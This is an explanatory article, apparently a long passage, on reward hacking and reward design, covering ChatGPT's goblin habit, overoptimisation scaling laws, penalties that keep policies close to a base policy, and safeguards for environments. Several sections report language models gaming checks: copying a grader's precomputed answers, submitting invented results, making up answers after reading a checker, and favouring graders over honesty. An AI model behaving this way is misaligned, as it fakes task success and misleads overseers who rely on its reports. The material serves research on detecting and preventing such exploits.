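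The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet the model also mentioned creatures without them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. If mentions rose from 1% to 5% of Nerdy replies, for example, they might have risen from 0.02% to 0.1% of other replies. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training, since one network produces both kinds of reply.

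Reusing outputs probably made the habit worse. Developers often train a model on examples written by an earlier version, and rewarded outputs with goblins can end up among them. The next model then starts out more likely to mention goblins and produces more such examples for the version after it. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example data for GPT-5.5, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

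After OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of the training data. Removing the reward alone would have left goblins in the reused training examples.

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, so the habit could outlast the setting that had rewarded it. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so its behavior can't be used to judge whether the repaired training works. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction OpenAI resorted to for Codex, which forbids the model to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question.

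## What the cases share, and what stronger optimisation does

The table compares eight of the cases, from the bicycle of 1998 to the goblins of 2026.

| Case | What earned reward | Task objective | What let the two separate | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Riding towards the goal | Reaching the goal | Riding away cost nothing | The rides circled the start |
| Racing boat | Hitting targets | Finishing the race | The targets reappeared | They watched the boat |
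| Brick stacking | Height of one face of the brick | Stacked bricks | Flipping the brick raised that face | They watched the arm |
| Step scores | Steps that looked correct | A correct solution | Trivial steps scored well, in any number | Accuracy on test problems fell |
| Confident phrasing | Graders' approval | Correct answers and honest doubt | Graders missed errors in assertive answers | Researchers checked the facts |
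| Long answers | A reward model's score | Helpful answers | Length alone could raise the score | Researchers compared answers of equal length |
| GPT-4o update | Users' thumbs-up, among other signals | Useful, candid replies | Users sometimes favour agreement | Replies after release were flattering |
| Goblins | A score for playfulness | A playful personality | Replies with creatures tended to score higher | Users complained, then OpenAI audited the scores |

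The reward was high in every case, so people noticed the problem only when they looked at something the reward didn't measure. Watching the behaviour was enough for the bicycle, the boat and the robot arm. But people can't tell from a confident tone whether an answer is wrong, or from a single playful reply that a model is making a habit of a word, so finding those problems took a separate measurement or a public release.

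The boat that circles for points and the chatbot that learns to sound certain were both rewarded for a signal that accompanied the objective as long as behaviour stayed ordinary. Boats that follow the course hit targets on the way, and in tests by Zhou and colleagues, answers that expressed certainty were right more often than hedged ones. Training then produced behaviour in which the signal no longer accompanied the objective.

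The faults differ, however. The boat really did hit every target it scored for, and it could score again by hitting the same targets. Counting hits more accurately would change nothing, but rewarding each target only once would stop the circling. A confident wrong answer already earns its score only once, but the grader scores it too highly. The fix therefore has to improve the grader's judgement, for example by giving the grader the facts or by scoring tone separately.

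The flipped brick fits neither description. The program measured the height correctly, and the arm didn't need to repeat anything, but height was a poor sign of a grasp. Step scores had both faults, because the model could collect them repeatedly and the reward model wrongly scored phrases such as "Thank you".

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that covers all of these faults. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

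$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either always cleans a room or never does. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but it can't raise the proxy by making the owner worse off.

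This safety disappears if the robot can randomise its choices. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen but cleans the bedroom only nine times out of ten. The proxy then averages 0.9 and the owner's total averages 1.9. If the robot switches to always cleaning the bedroom and never the kitchen, the proxy rises to 1 and the owner's total falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies in the same order.

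The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start and stick to the result. Suppose the two rewards agree on the best and worst policies, and the coin chooses between them. Another policy might be worth as much as a 60% chance of the best policy under the proxy, but only a 40% chance under the true reward. Switching from a fair coin to that policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. The proxy is unhackable only if the two percentages agree for every policy, in which case both rewards rank all policies identically.

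Potential-based shaping meets this condition in discounted tasks that never end, because it changes the return of every policy by the same amount, but few other proxies do. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because the theorem still applies to them. However, unhackable proxies that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward always exist for a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike.

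Other proxies can still be useful. A proxy is hackable if any harmful change of policy exists, even if training never makes that change or the loss is tiny. The definition also covers cases of little concern. Skalse and colleagues note that a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable, though an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict, and that designers had so far usually avoided reward hacking in practice. They conclude that designers must limit either the policies available to the agent or the amount of optimisation.

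### How far a language model can optimise a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a language model optimises a proxy. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward instead. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on comparisons labelled with those scores. They then optimised a language model's answers against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n sampling*, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

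The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy continued to rise. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The true reward, measured from its starting value, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much optimisation raises the true reward, and $\beta$ how quickly that gain shrinks. Both depend on the optimisation method and the proxy.

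Setting the slope to zero gives the distance $d$ at which to stop. For best-of-n, this is $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the gain has fallen back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it is $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain has fallen back to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance.

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n. The gain peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 answers per question. It would fall to zero at a divergence of 16, which takes about 24 million answers per question. Best-of-n therefore becomes impractical before it loses the whole gain, but reinforcement learning has no such limit. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

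The researchers chose the formula for best-of-n after seeing results only for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held at 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

The KL penalty did not improve the true reward at any given distance from the starting model. It made training settle earlier on the same curve, so stopping early would have worked as well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

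They also explain why the true reward can fall rather than just level off. If a proxy's errors were random noise that varied as much as true quality, true quality would still rise with more optimisation, but only half as much as the score did. A fall requires something else, such as a relationship that breaks down outside the training data, as the link between length and quality does once a model starts padding.

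The experiment defines the large reward model's score as the truth, so it can't capture errors that come from people misjudging answers, as happens with confident phrasing.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A correction for length changed the curve but did not prevent the decline.

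Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the amount of preference data limits the gain. In a simplified model where the true rewards of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that the gain from optimisation is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Beyond a $K$ of about $\log(pM)$, moving further from the original model can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Data raises it slowly. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by about 37%.

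They tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. The best true reward grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted. But $\log M$ fitted almost as well in the main experiment, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2% for $\sqrt{\log M}$. The evidence is therefore stronger for very slow growth than for the exact formula. They selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a language model by reinforcement learning.

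### The car that blocked the ramp

Those curves decline smoothly, but a decline can also be sudden. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: directing traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the video game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and also recorded the true reward.

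In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The objective is to keep everyone's journey short, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Agents with smaller networks slowed the traffic slightly and merged. Those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the cars on the highway never had to brake.

Suppose there are 20 cars, one of which is waiting on a ramp. If it merges, all 20 drive at 20 metres per second. If it waits forever, the other 19 drive at 22 and the average across all 20 is 20.9. Waiting therefore raises the proxy, average speed, by 4.5%, even though the passenger in the waiting car never arrives.

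For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as networks grew, and in four of these cases the drop was abrupt. Pan and colleagues call such shifts *phase transitions*. The larger network had switched to a different strategy, so the drop was hard to predict from the results for smaller networks.

The agents' abilities also varied in other ways. In Riverraid, the proxy put too little weight on smooth flying, and longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In a traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward.

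More capable agents sometimes did better on the true reward. In another version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded staying alive and firing as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start.

Two of the five failures are less clear than the others because they depend on how the researchers defined the true reward. The insulin proxy measured medical risk, and larger networks reduced that risk but used more insulin. This counts as a failure only because the researchers took the true reward to be the total cost to a patient with little money. In the pandemic task, the larger network kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early, but it scored lower on the true reward because the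 researchers included the political damage from acting early. The researchers wrote all nine proxies to be faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail.

Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward was not enough to prevent these failures, since the correlation was positive in most of the tasks, including some where the agent exploited the proxy. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. Every detector they report performed close to chance on at least one task.

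Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no comparable effect of model size. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best true reward at nearly the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and true reward. They tested only two sizes, and both models could already write fluent answers before optimisation. In the traffic task, by contrast, a network's size may have determined whether it found the blocking strategy.

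### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Average speed is a sensible proxy when people drive normally, because they don't park on ramps to help others go faster. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on this observation. They start from a *base policy*, such as typical human driving or a language model before RLHF. A proxy is reasonable if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward in the situations the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

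This definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. The two rewards can disagree by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches, and a mediocre optimised policy does not count as hacking if it is no worse than the base policy.

The definition also yields a guarantee. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the gains over the base policy, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

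$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

provided that the new policy never does anything the base policy never does. The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's situations and actions depart from the usual ones. If the new policy keeps entirely to things that made up 20% of the base policy's behaviour, in the same proportions as before, then $\chi^2 = 1/0.2 - 1 = 4$.

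With $r = 0.8$, the amount to subtract is $\sqrt{0.36 \times 4} = 1.2$. A proxy gain of 1.8 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.75. For a proxy gain of 1, the lower limit is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any true gain. A weaker correlation requires a larger proxy gain to justify the same departure from ordinary behaviour.

The formula suggests training on the proxy return minus a penalty:

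$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy.

The chi-squared penalty differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. First, it compares the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it chooses. For example, giving slightly less insulin at every step barely changes the actions but can move a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Second, it grows much faster when a policy does something that was very rare before.

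Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on three tasks from Pan and colleagues' study, as well as on a chatbot whose true reward came from a larger reward model and a grid where a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing where all the tomatoes look watered. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better. Traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

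| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the base policy. The chi-squared penalty prevented this in all five tasks, and in the traffic and insulin tasks it did nearly as well as training on the true reward. In the pandemic task it recovered little of the possible gain, perhaps because good policies there differ greatly from the base policy. For the chatbot, it outperformed the KL penalty, but by less than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

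The comparison also makes both penalties look better than they are, because the table reports each one at the strength that worked best by the true reward, which a designer would not normally know. The formula for $\lambda$ has a similar problem, since calculating $r$ requires some measurements of the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition, so the approach is still under development.

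### Exploits in reasoning models

These early experiments used small networks or language models far weaker than today's. The May 2026 study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues is more recent, though its frontier models date from 2025. It measures how often finished models exploit a faulty task specification in settings that differ from their training, rather than tracking a proxy during training.

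In the four pairs of open-weight models where extra reinforcement learning had increased exploitation, exploits rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. All of these models had trained on mathematics and programming problems, so they may have learned habits that carried over most easily to similar tasks. But the increase in the other settings suggests that the effect extends beyond such tasks. In one of those settings, a customer service agent can improve its rating by sharing the feedback link less often with angry customers.

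Greater ability explains part of the increase. Before the extra training, some models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit them. A low rate of exploitation in a weak model is therefore poor evidence that a stronger one won't exploit them. The same was true of the small networks in the traffic task.

More reasoning before an answer had a weaker effect. All six models in this test exploited the specification more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models exploited it at least as often with no reasoning as at high effort. For every model, more reasoning reduced exploitation in at least one setting.

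When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the models not to use the particular exploit, the exploit rate fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The rate fell almost to zero in a setting where the model could reach a sales quota by recording invalid sales, but it fell much less in programming tasks with an incorrect test. A developer can forbid only the exploits that someone has thought of, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller.

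Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell how much of this behaviour comes from exploits that earned reward in training and how much from the style of reasoning that training produces, because they had no access to the frontier models' training data.

### Pursuing reward or repeating a habit

Training made the bicycle agent more likely to circle because circling had earned reward, but the agent had no concept of reward. A language model, however, has been trained on text about graders and tests, and could infer what a grader rewards and act on it.

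Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one example, they asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Such examples are suggestive, but a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and what it writes doesn't always match what it does.

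They therefore changed the model's beliefs and watched whether its behaviour followed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, these documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while the developer's leadership prefers ordinary for-loops. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is

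$$\text{grader gap} = f_{\text{grader}} - f_{\text{developer}}$$

where $f_{\text{grader}}$ is how often the model uses comprehensions when it believes the grader wants them, and $f_{\text{developer}}$ how often when it believes the developer does. If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 points. A model that writes comprehensions out of habit does so equally often in both copies and has a gap of zero. Setting the grader against the developer also means that a general tendency to use whatever the documents praised can't produce a gap by itself.

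Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training for OpenAI's o3 model. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while preferences between other authorities, such as users and the developer, stayed comparatively flat. The effect went beyond coding style. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. Late in training, its honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than it had early on.

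Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, trained a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to exploit rewards. That version had a gap of 86 points on this measure, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Another model trained in the same way changed much less. The unmodified model's gap shows that a model can favour the grader without deliberate training in exploitation. The main result comes from a single training run, and the measure doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model may value approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other goal.

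A model can exploit a reward without seeking it. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult software tests without considering how the reward works. The goblins look more like this kind of learned habit than like reward-seeking. ChatGPT also mentioned them when the Nerdy reward did not apply, and a model that was pursuing that reward and knew when it applied would have had no reason to do so.

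In the missing-file test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program that would check its work, then made up an answer. This looks more like a response to that program, but a single transcript can't rule out that the model habitually fills in whatever a check requires.

This distinction affects how well correcting the reward works. A habit should weaken once it stops earning reward and developers remove examples of it from reused training data. A reward-seeking model may change only its prediction of what the grader will reward. It would then pass the same tests as a model that had learned the task objective, and the two might behave differently only in situations they treated as ungraded.

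## Designing and testing an auxiliary reward

A designer can find many loopholes before training by working out how much reward different behaviours would earn. For example, a model race car on a track with five checkpoints might earn 50 for finishing, plus an auxiliary reward of 10 each time it crosses a checkpoint in the right direction. A crash subtracts 20. The attempt ends when the car finishes, crashes or reaches 1,000 steps. Similarly, an assistant that answers factual questions might earn 1 if its answer matches an answer key, plus an auxiliary reward of 0.2 for each source it cites, because carefully researched answers tend to cite sources.

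### Measuring the task separately

The designer should first decide how to measure success independently of the reward. For the car, the metrics could be the share of attempts that finish and the average time they take. For the assistant, people with access to the sources could grade a sample of its answers, counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

The metric also has to cover damage that the reward ignores. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains an agent on it and revises it. One simulated care robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the environment's built-in reward. Counting scratched itches would not have revealed that the robot once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

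The metric should stay out of the reward, because training would otherwise optimise it too. A designer who keeps revising the reward until the metric improves is also optimising the metric, though more slowly, so the final test should use tracks or questions that were not used in the design.

### Looking for loopholes on paper

Three questions expose most of the faults in the earlier cases:

- **Can the agent earn the reward twice?** The car can drive back and forth over one checkpoint, and the assistant can cite ten sources instead of one.
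- **Can it earn the reward without doing the task?** The car keeps its checkpoint rewards if it crashes, and the assistant gets 0.2 for a source under a wrong answer.
- **Can it earn the reward by appearance alone?** The assistant can cite a page that has nothing to do with its answer. The car can't do anything similar if sensors in the track register its position, but it might if a camera judged its progress.

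The designer then writes down a few good and bad behaviours and adds up the reward each would earn. A car that finishes earns 100, but one that shuttles back and forth over the first checkpoint, crossing it forwards every ten steps, earns 1,000. Standing still earns 0, and crashing after the third checkpoint earns 10. An assistant that gives a right answer with one source earns 1.2, but one that gives a wrong answer with ten irrelevant sources earns 2.

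When the total reward for a bad behaviour is hard to calculate, the designer can script the behaviour and measure what it earns. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did this with the rewards supplied for two simulated humanoid tasks, walking and crawling. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters, two of the paper's authors, judged all nine unnatural. Training might have favoured odd gaits, so the researchers also scripted a robot that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward, so the reward itself was at fault.

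### Crashing or staying parked

In the race, crashing earns more than standing still. This may not matter in a video game, but some published rewards for autonomous driving have the same fault. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined ten of them in detail in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*. For nine of the ten, they could compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher return, although one of these seven was for a racing game.

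The clearest example comes from CARLA, a driving simulator. Its reward function paid 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It charged 2 for moving fully out of the lane and 0.00002 for total damage to the car. For a one-kilometre trip at 60 km/h, the undiscounted returns are

$$G_{\text{success}} = 1000 + 3 = 1003$$
$$G_{\text{crash}} \approx 500 + 3 - 2 = 501$$
$$G_{\text{idle}} = 0$$

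The crash itself costs about as much as two metres of progress earn.

The other two reward functions did rank staying parked above a crash, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk they would accept. A reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

$$G_{\text{idle}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of arriving safely. In one of these papers, a car had to cross an intersection. Success returned 0.8, waiting until time ran out −1 and a crash −10.1, which gives $p = 0.83$. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one attempt in six. The most cautious of the nine would accept about one crash per kilometre. According to Knox and colleagues, this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States, by their rough estimate.

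"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first five means the reward function has a fault, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the 8 examined in detail discussed a guarantee |
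| Preference order | The reward ranks outcomes differently from people | 7 of 9 failed |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people do | 9 of 9 failed |
| Learnable loopholes | Training leads to bad behaviour that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | The reward omits an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 failed |
| Redundant attributes | The reward counts the same outcome twice | No count given |
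| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward until the agent did well | 8 of 8 whose authors described the process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 failed |

Some of these judgements are subjective, especially those about missing attributes, and the returns rest on assumed speeds and route lengths. But the gap between 501 and 0 is too large for them to matter. The low number of loopholes is less reassuring than it looks, because Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error had removed the obvious ones. In their mild case, a racing car stayed in the middle of the track because it was rewarded for doing so.

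CARLA's crash penalty would have to be about a million points to rule out any driver who crashes more than once in 1,000 trips, but a beginner that crashes constantly might then learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. To find that value, they propose expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation already does this for deaths, valuing a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

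### Choosing a form

The table shows what the race car would earn under five versions of the checkpoint reward. The difference version gives each state a potential of 10 per checkpoint passed and resets it to zero when the attempt ends, as the theorem on potentials requires.

| Checkpoint reward | Finish | Shuttle | Stand still | Crash | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every crossing | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 0.18 |
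| Every crossing, up to 50 in total | 100 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 0.55 |
| First crossing only | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Difference in potential | 50 | 0 | 0 | −20 | 1 |
| First crossing, paid only on finishing | 100 | 0 | 0 | −20 | 1 |

The last column compares each version with the ranking of a designer who puts finishing first, crashing last, and shuttling level with standing still. It uses a measure proposed by Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*:

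$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs of behaviours that the reward and the person rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A value of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means the order is reversed. The measure requires only a person's ranking, so it also works when nobody can write down the true reward.

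Muslimani and colleagues tested the measure with 11 practitioners, who chose between reward functions for the hungry creature that Booth and colleagues had used. Practitioners who saw the measure were 41% more successful at picking a reward function that trained a good policy. However, the measure ignores the size of each error. In the table, the cap agrees better with the designer than the one-time reward does, yet shuttling earns five times as much under the cap as under the one-time reward.

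Rewarding only first crossings stops the shuttling but ranks crashing above standing still. The last two versions both rank the behaviours correctly, but under the last one, a car that has never finished gets no reward for its checkpoints, which defeats their purpose. The difference version rewards every checkpoint and takes the reward back if the attempt fails, so it is the best choice for the race.

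The assistant needs a different solution.

| Reward for sources | Right, one good source | Right, ten irrelevant sources | Wrong, ten irrelevant sources | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every source | 1.2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| First source only | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Every source, if the answer is right | 1.2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| First source only, if the answer is right | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| First source that supports the answer, if it is right | 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

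Limiting the number of sources prevents padding, and rewarding sources only when the answer is right removes the incentive to add them to wrong answers. Neither condition distinguishes good sources from irrelevant ones, so a person or model has to read the cited page. Even the last version gives a wrong answer the same reward as "I don't know", which encourages guessing. A penalty for errors or a calibration reward would give the two different scores.

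### Watching the two numbers during training

During training, the designer should record the auxiliary reward separately from the base reward and regularly measure the task metric. If, for example, the assistant's average number of sources rises from one to four while its accuracy stays at 62%, it is earning reward for extra sources that don't make its answers more accurate.

An auxiliary reward should rise before the metric does, so a stalled metric doesn't prove exploitation. A car that reaches the third checkpoint instead of the first has improved even if it has never finished. The designer can distinguish progress from exploitation by checking what a faultless attempt would earn. If the car still received 10 for every crossing, an average above 50 could come only from repeated crossings. If the average is lower, someone has to watch the attempts to tell which is happening.

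If the metric peaks and then falls, more of the same training is unlikely to help. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, as optimisation of a proxy gets stronger, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. The proof concerns methods that select among a finished model's answers, so it doesn't strictly apply to training. The training failures described by Pan and colleagues were sometimes abrupt. Saving earlier versions of the model lets the designer return to the peak even if the fall is abrupt.

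### Treating the written reward as evidence

All of this assumes that the designer anticipates the relevant bad behaviours. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, instead make the agent treat the reward it receives as possibly wrong. Their example is a robot whose designer, Alice, wants it to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, so she doesn't think of lava and her reward doesn't penalise it. A robot that simply maximises this reward will cross lava if that is the shortest route.

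Inverse reward design treats the written reward as an observation about what Alice wants. It assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour on the training maps. If a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass, the probability of writing weights $\tilde w$ when the intended weights are $w^*$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big)$$

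where $\tilde\phi$ contains the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces on the training maps, and $\beta$ reflects how good the designer is at this. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from $\tilde w$ to the probable values of $w^*$. Because the training maps have no lava, every weight for lava would have led to the same behaviour there. The written weight therefore reveals nothing about whether Alice minds lava.

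The robot must then plan cautiously. Suppose each step earns a reward of −1, and a short route takes five steps and crosses one lava cell, while a detour takes nine steps and avoids lava. If the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, the short route's total reward is −15, −5 or 5. Its average of −5 is higher than the detour's −9, so a robot that maximises the average still crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot compare the worst cases instead, −15 and −9, so it takes the detour.

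In experiments on small grids, the method reliably kept the robot off the lava when the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. The robot also avoided a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors agreed during training, but one later read lava as a target, and the robot went instead to a target that both sensors recognised. The method worked less well when a classifier that had never seen lava first sorted the terrain into known types.

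Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and that the method requires solving a planning problem during inference. The method also can't repair a reward that already fails in training. If the race car scores highest on the training track by driving back and forth over a checkpoint, the method will treat that behaviour as evidence of what the designer wants.

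Later methods mostly collect more information from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and combines these as observations of the true reward, which reduced their effort and gave better results. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) no longer requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) selects the test environments most likely to improve the reward. Some of these did not look difficult, such as a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, which exposed a reward that made the car crash. The designers in this experiment were simulated.

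A more recent method, from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty, 2025), could handle the shuttling car. It keeps the hand-written reward and learns a correction from people's choices between behaviours. A reward that produces terrible behaviour may need correcting on only a few transitions, such as backing over a checkpoint. On a set of reward-hacking tasks, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

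### Hardening the environment

An agent may also find its loophole in the files and programs around the task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models tools and multi-step jobs in data processing, log analysis and programming. In one job, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. It found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, noticed that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented results with an empty model file.

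Thaman tested four ways of hardening the environment, separately and together. The table shows the share of runs that contained an exploit.

| Environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5% |
| File names or intermediate data vary at random | 5.2% |
| The grader verifies each step | 4.4% |
| The model can open only the files it needs | 4.1% |
| The grader runs out of reach and rejects malformed output | 3.8% |
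| All four | 0.8% |

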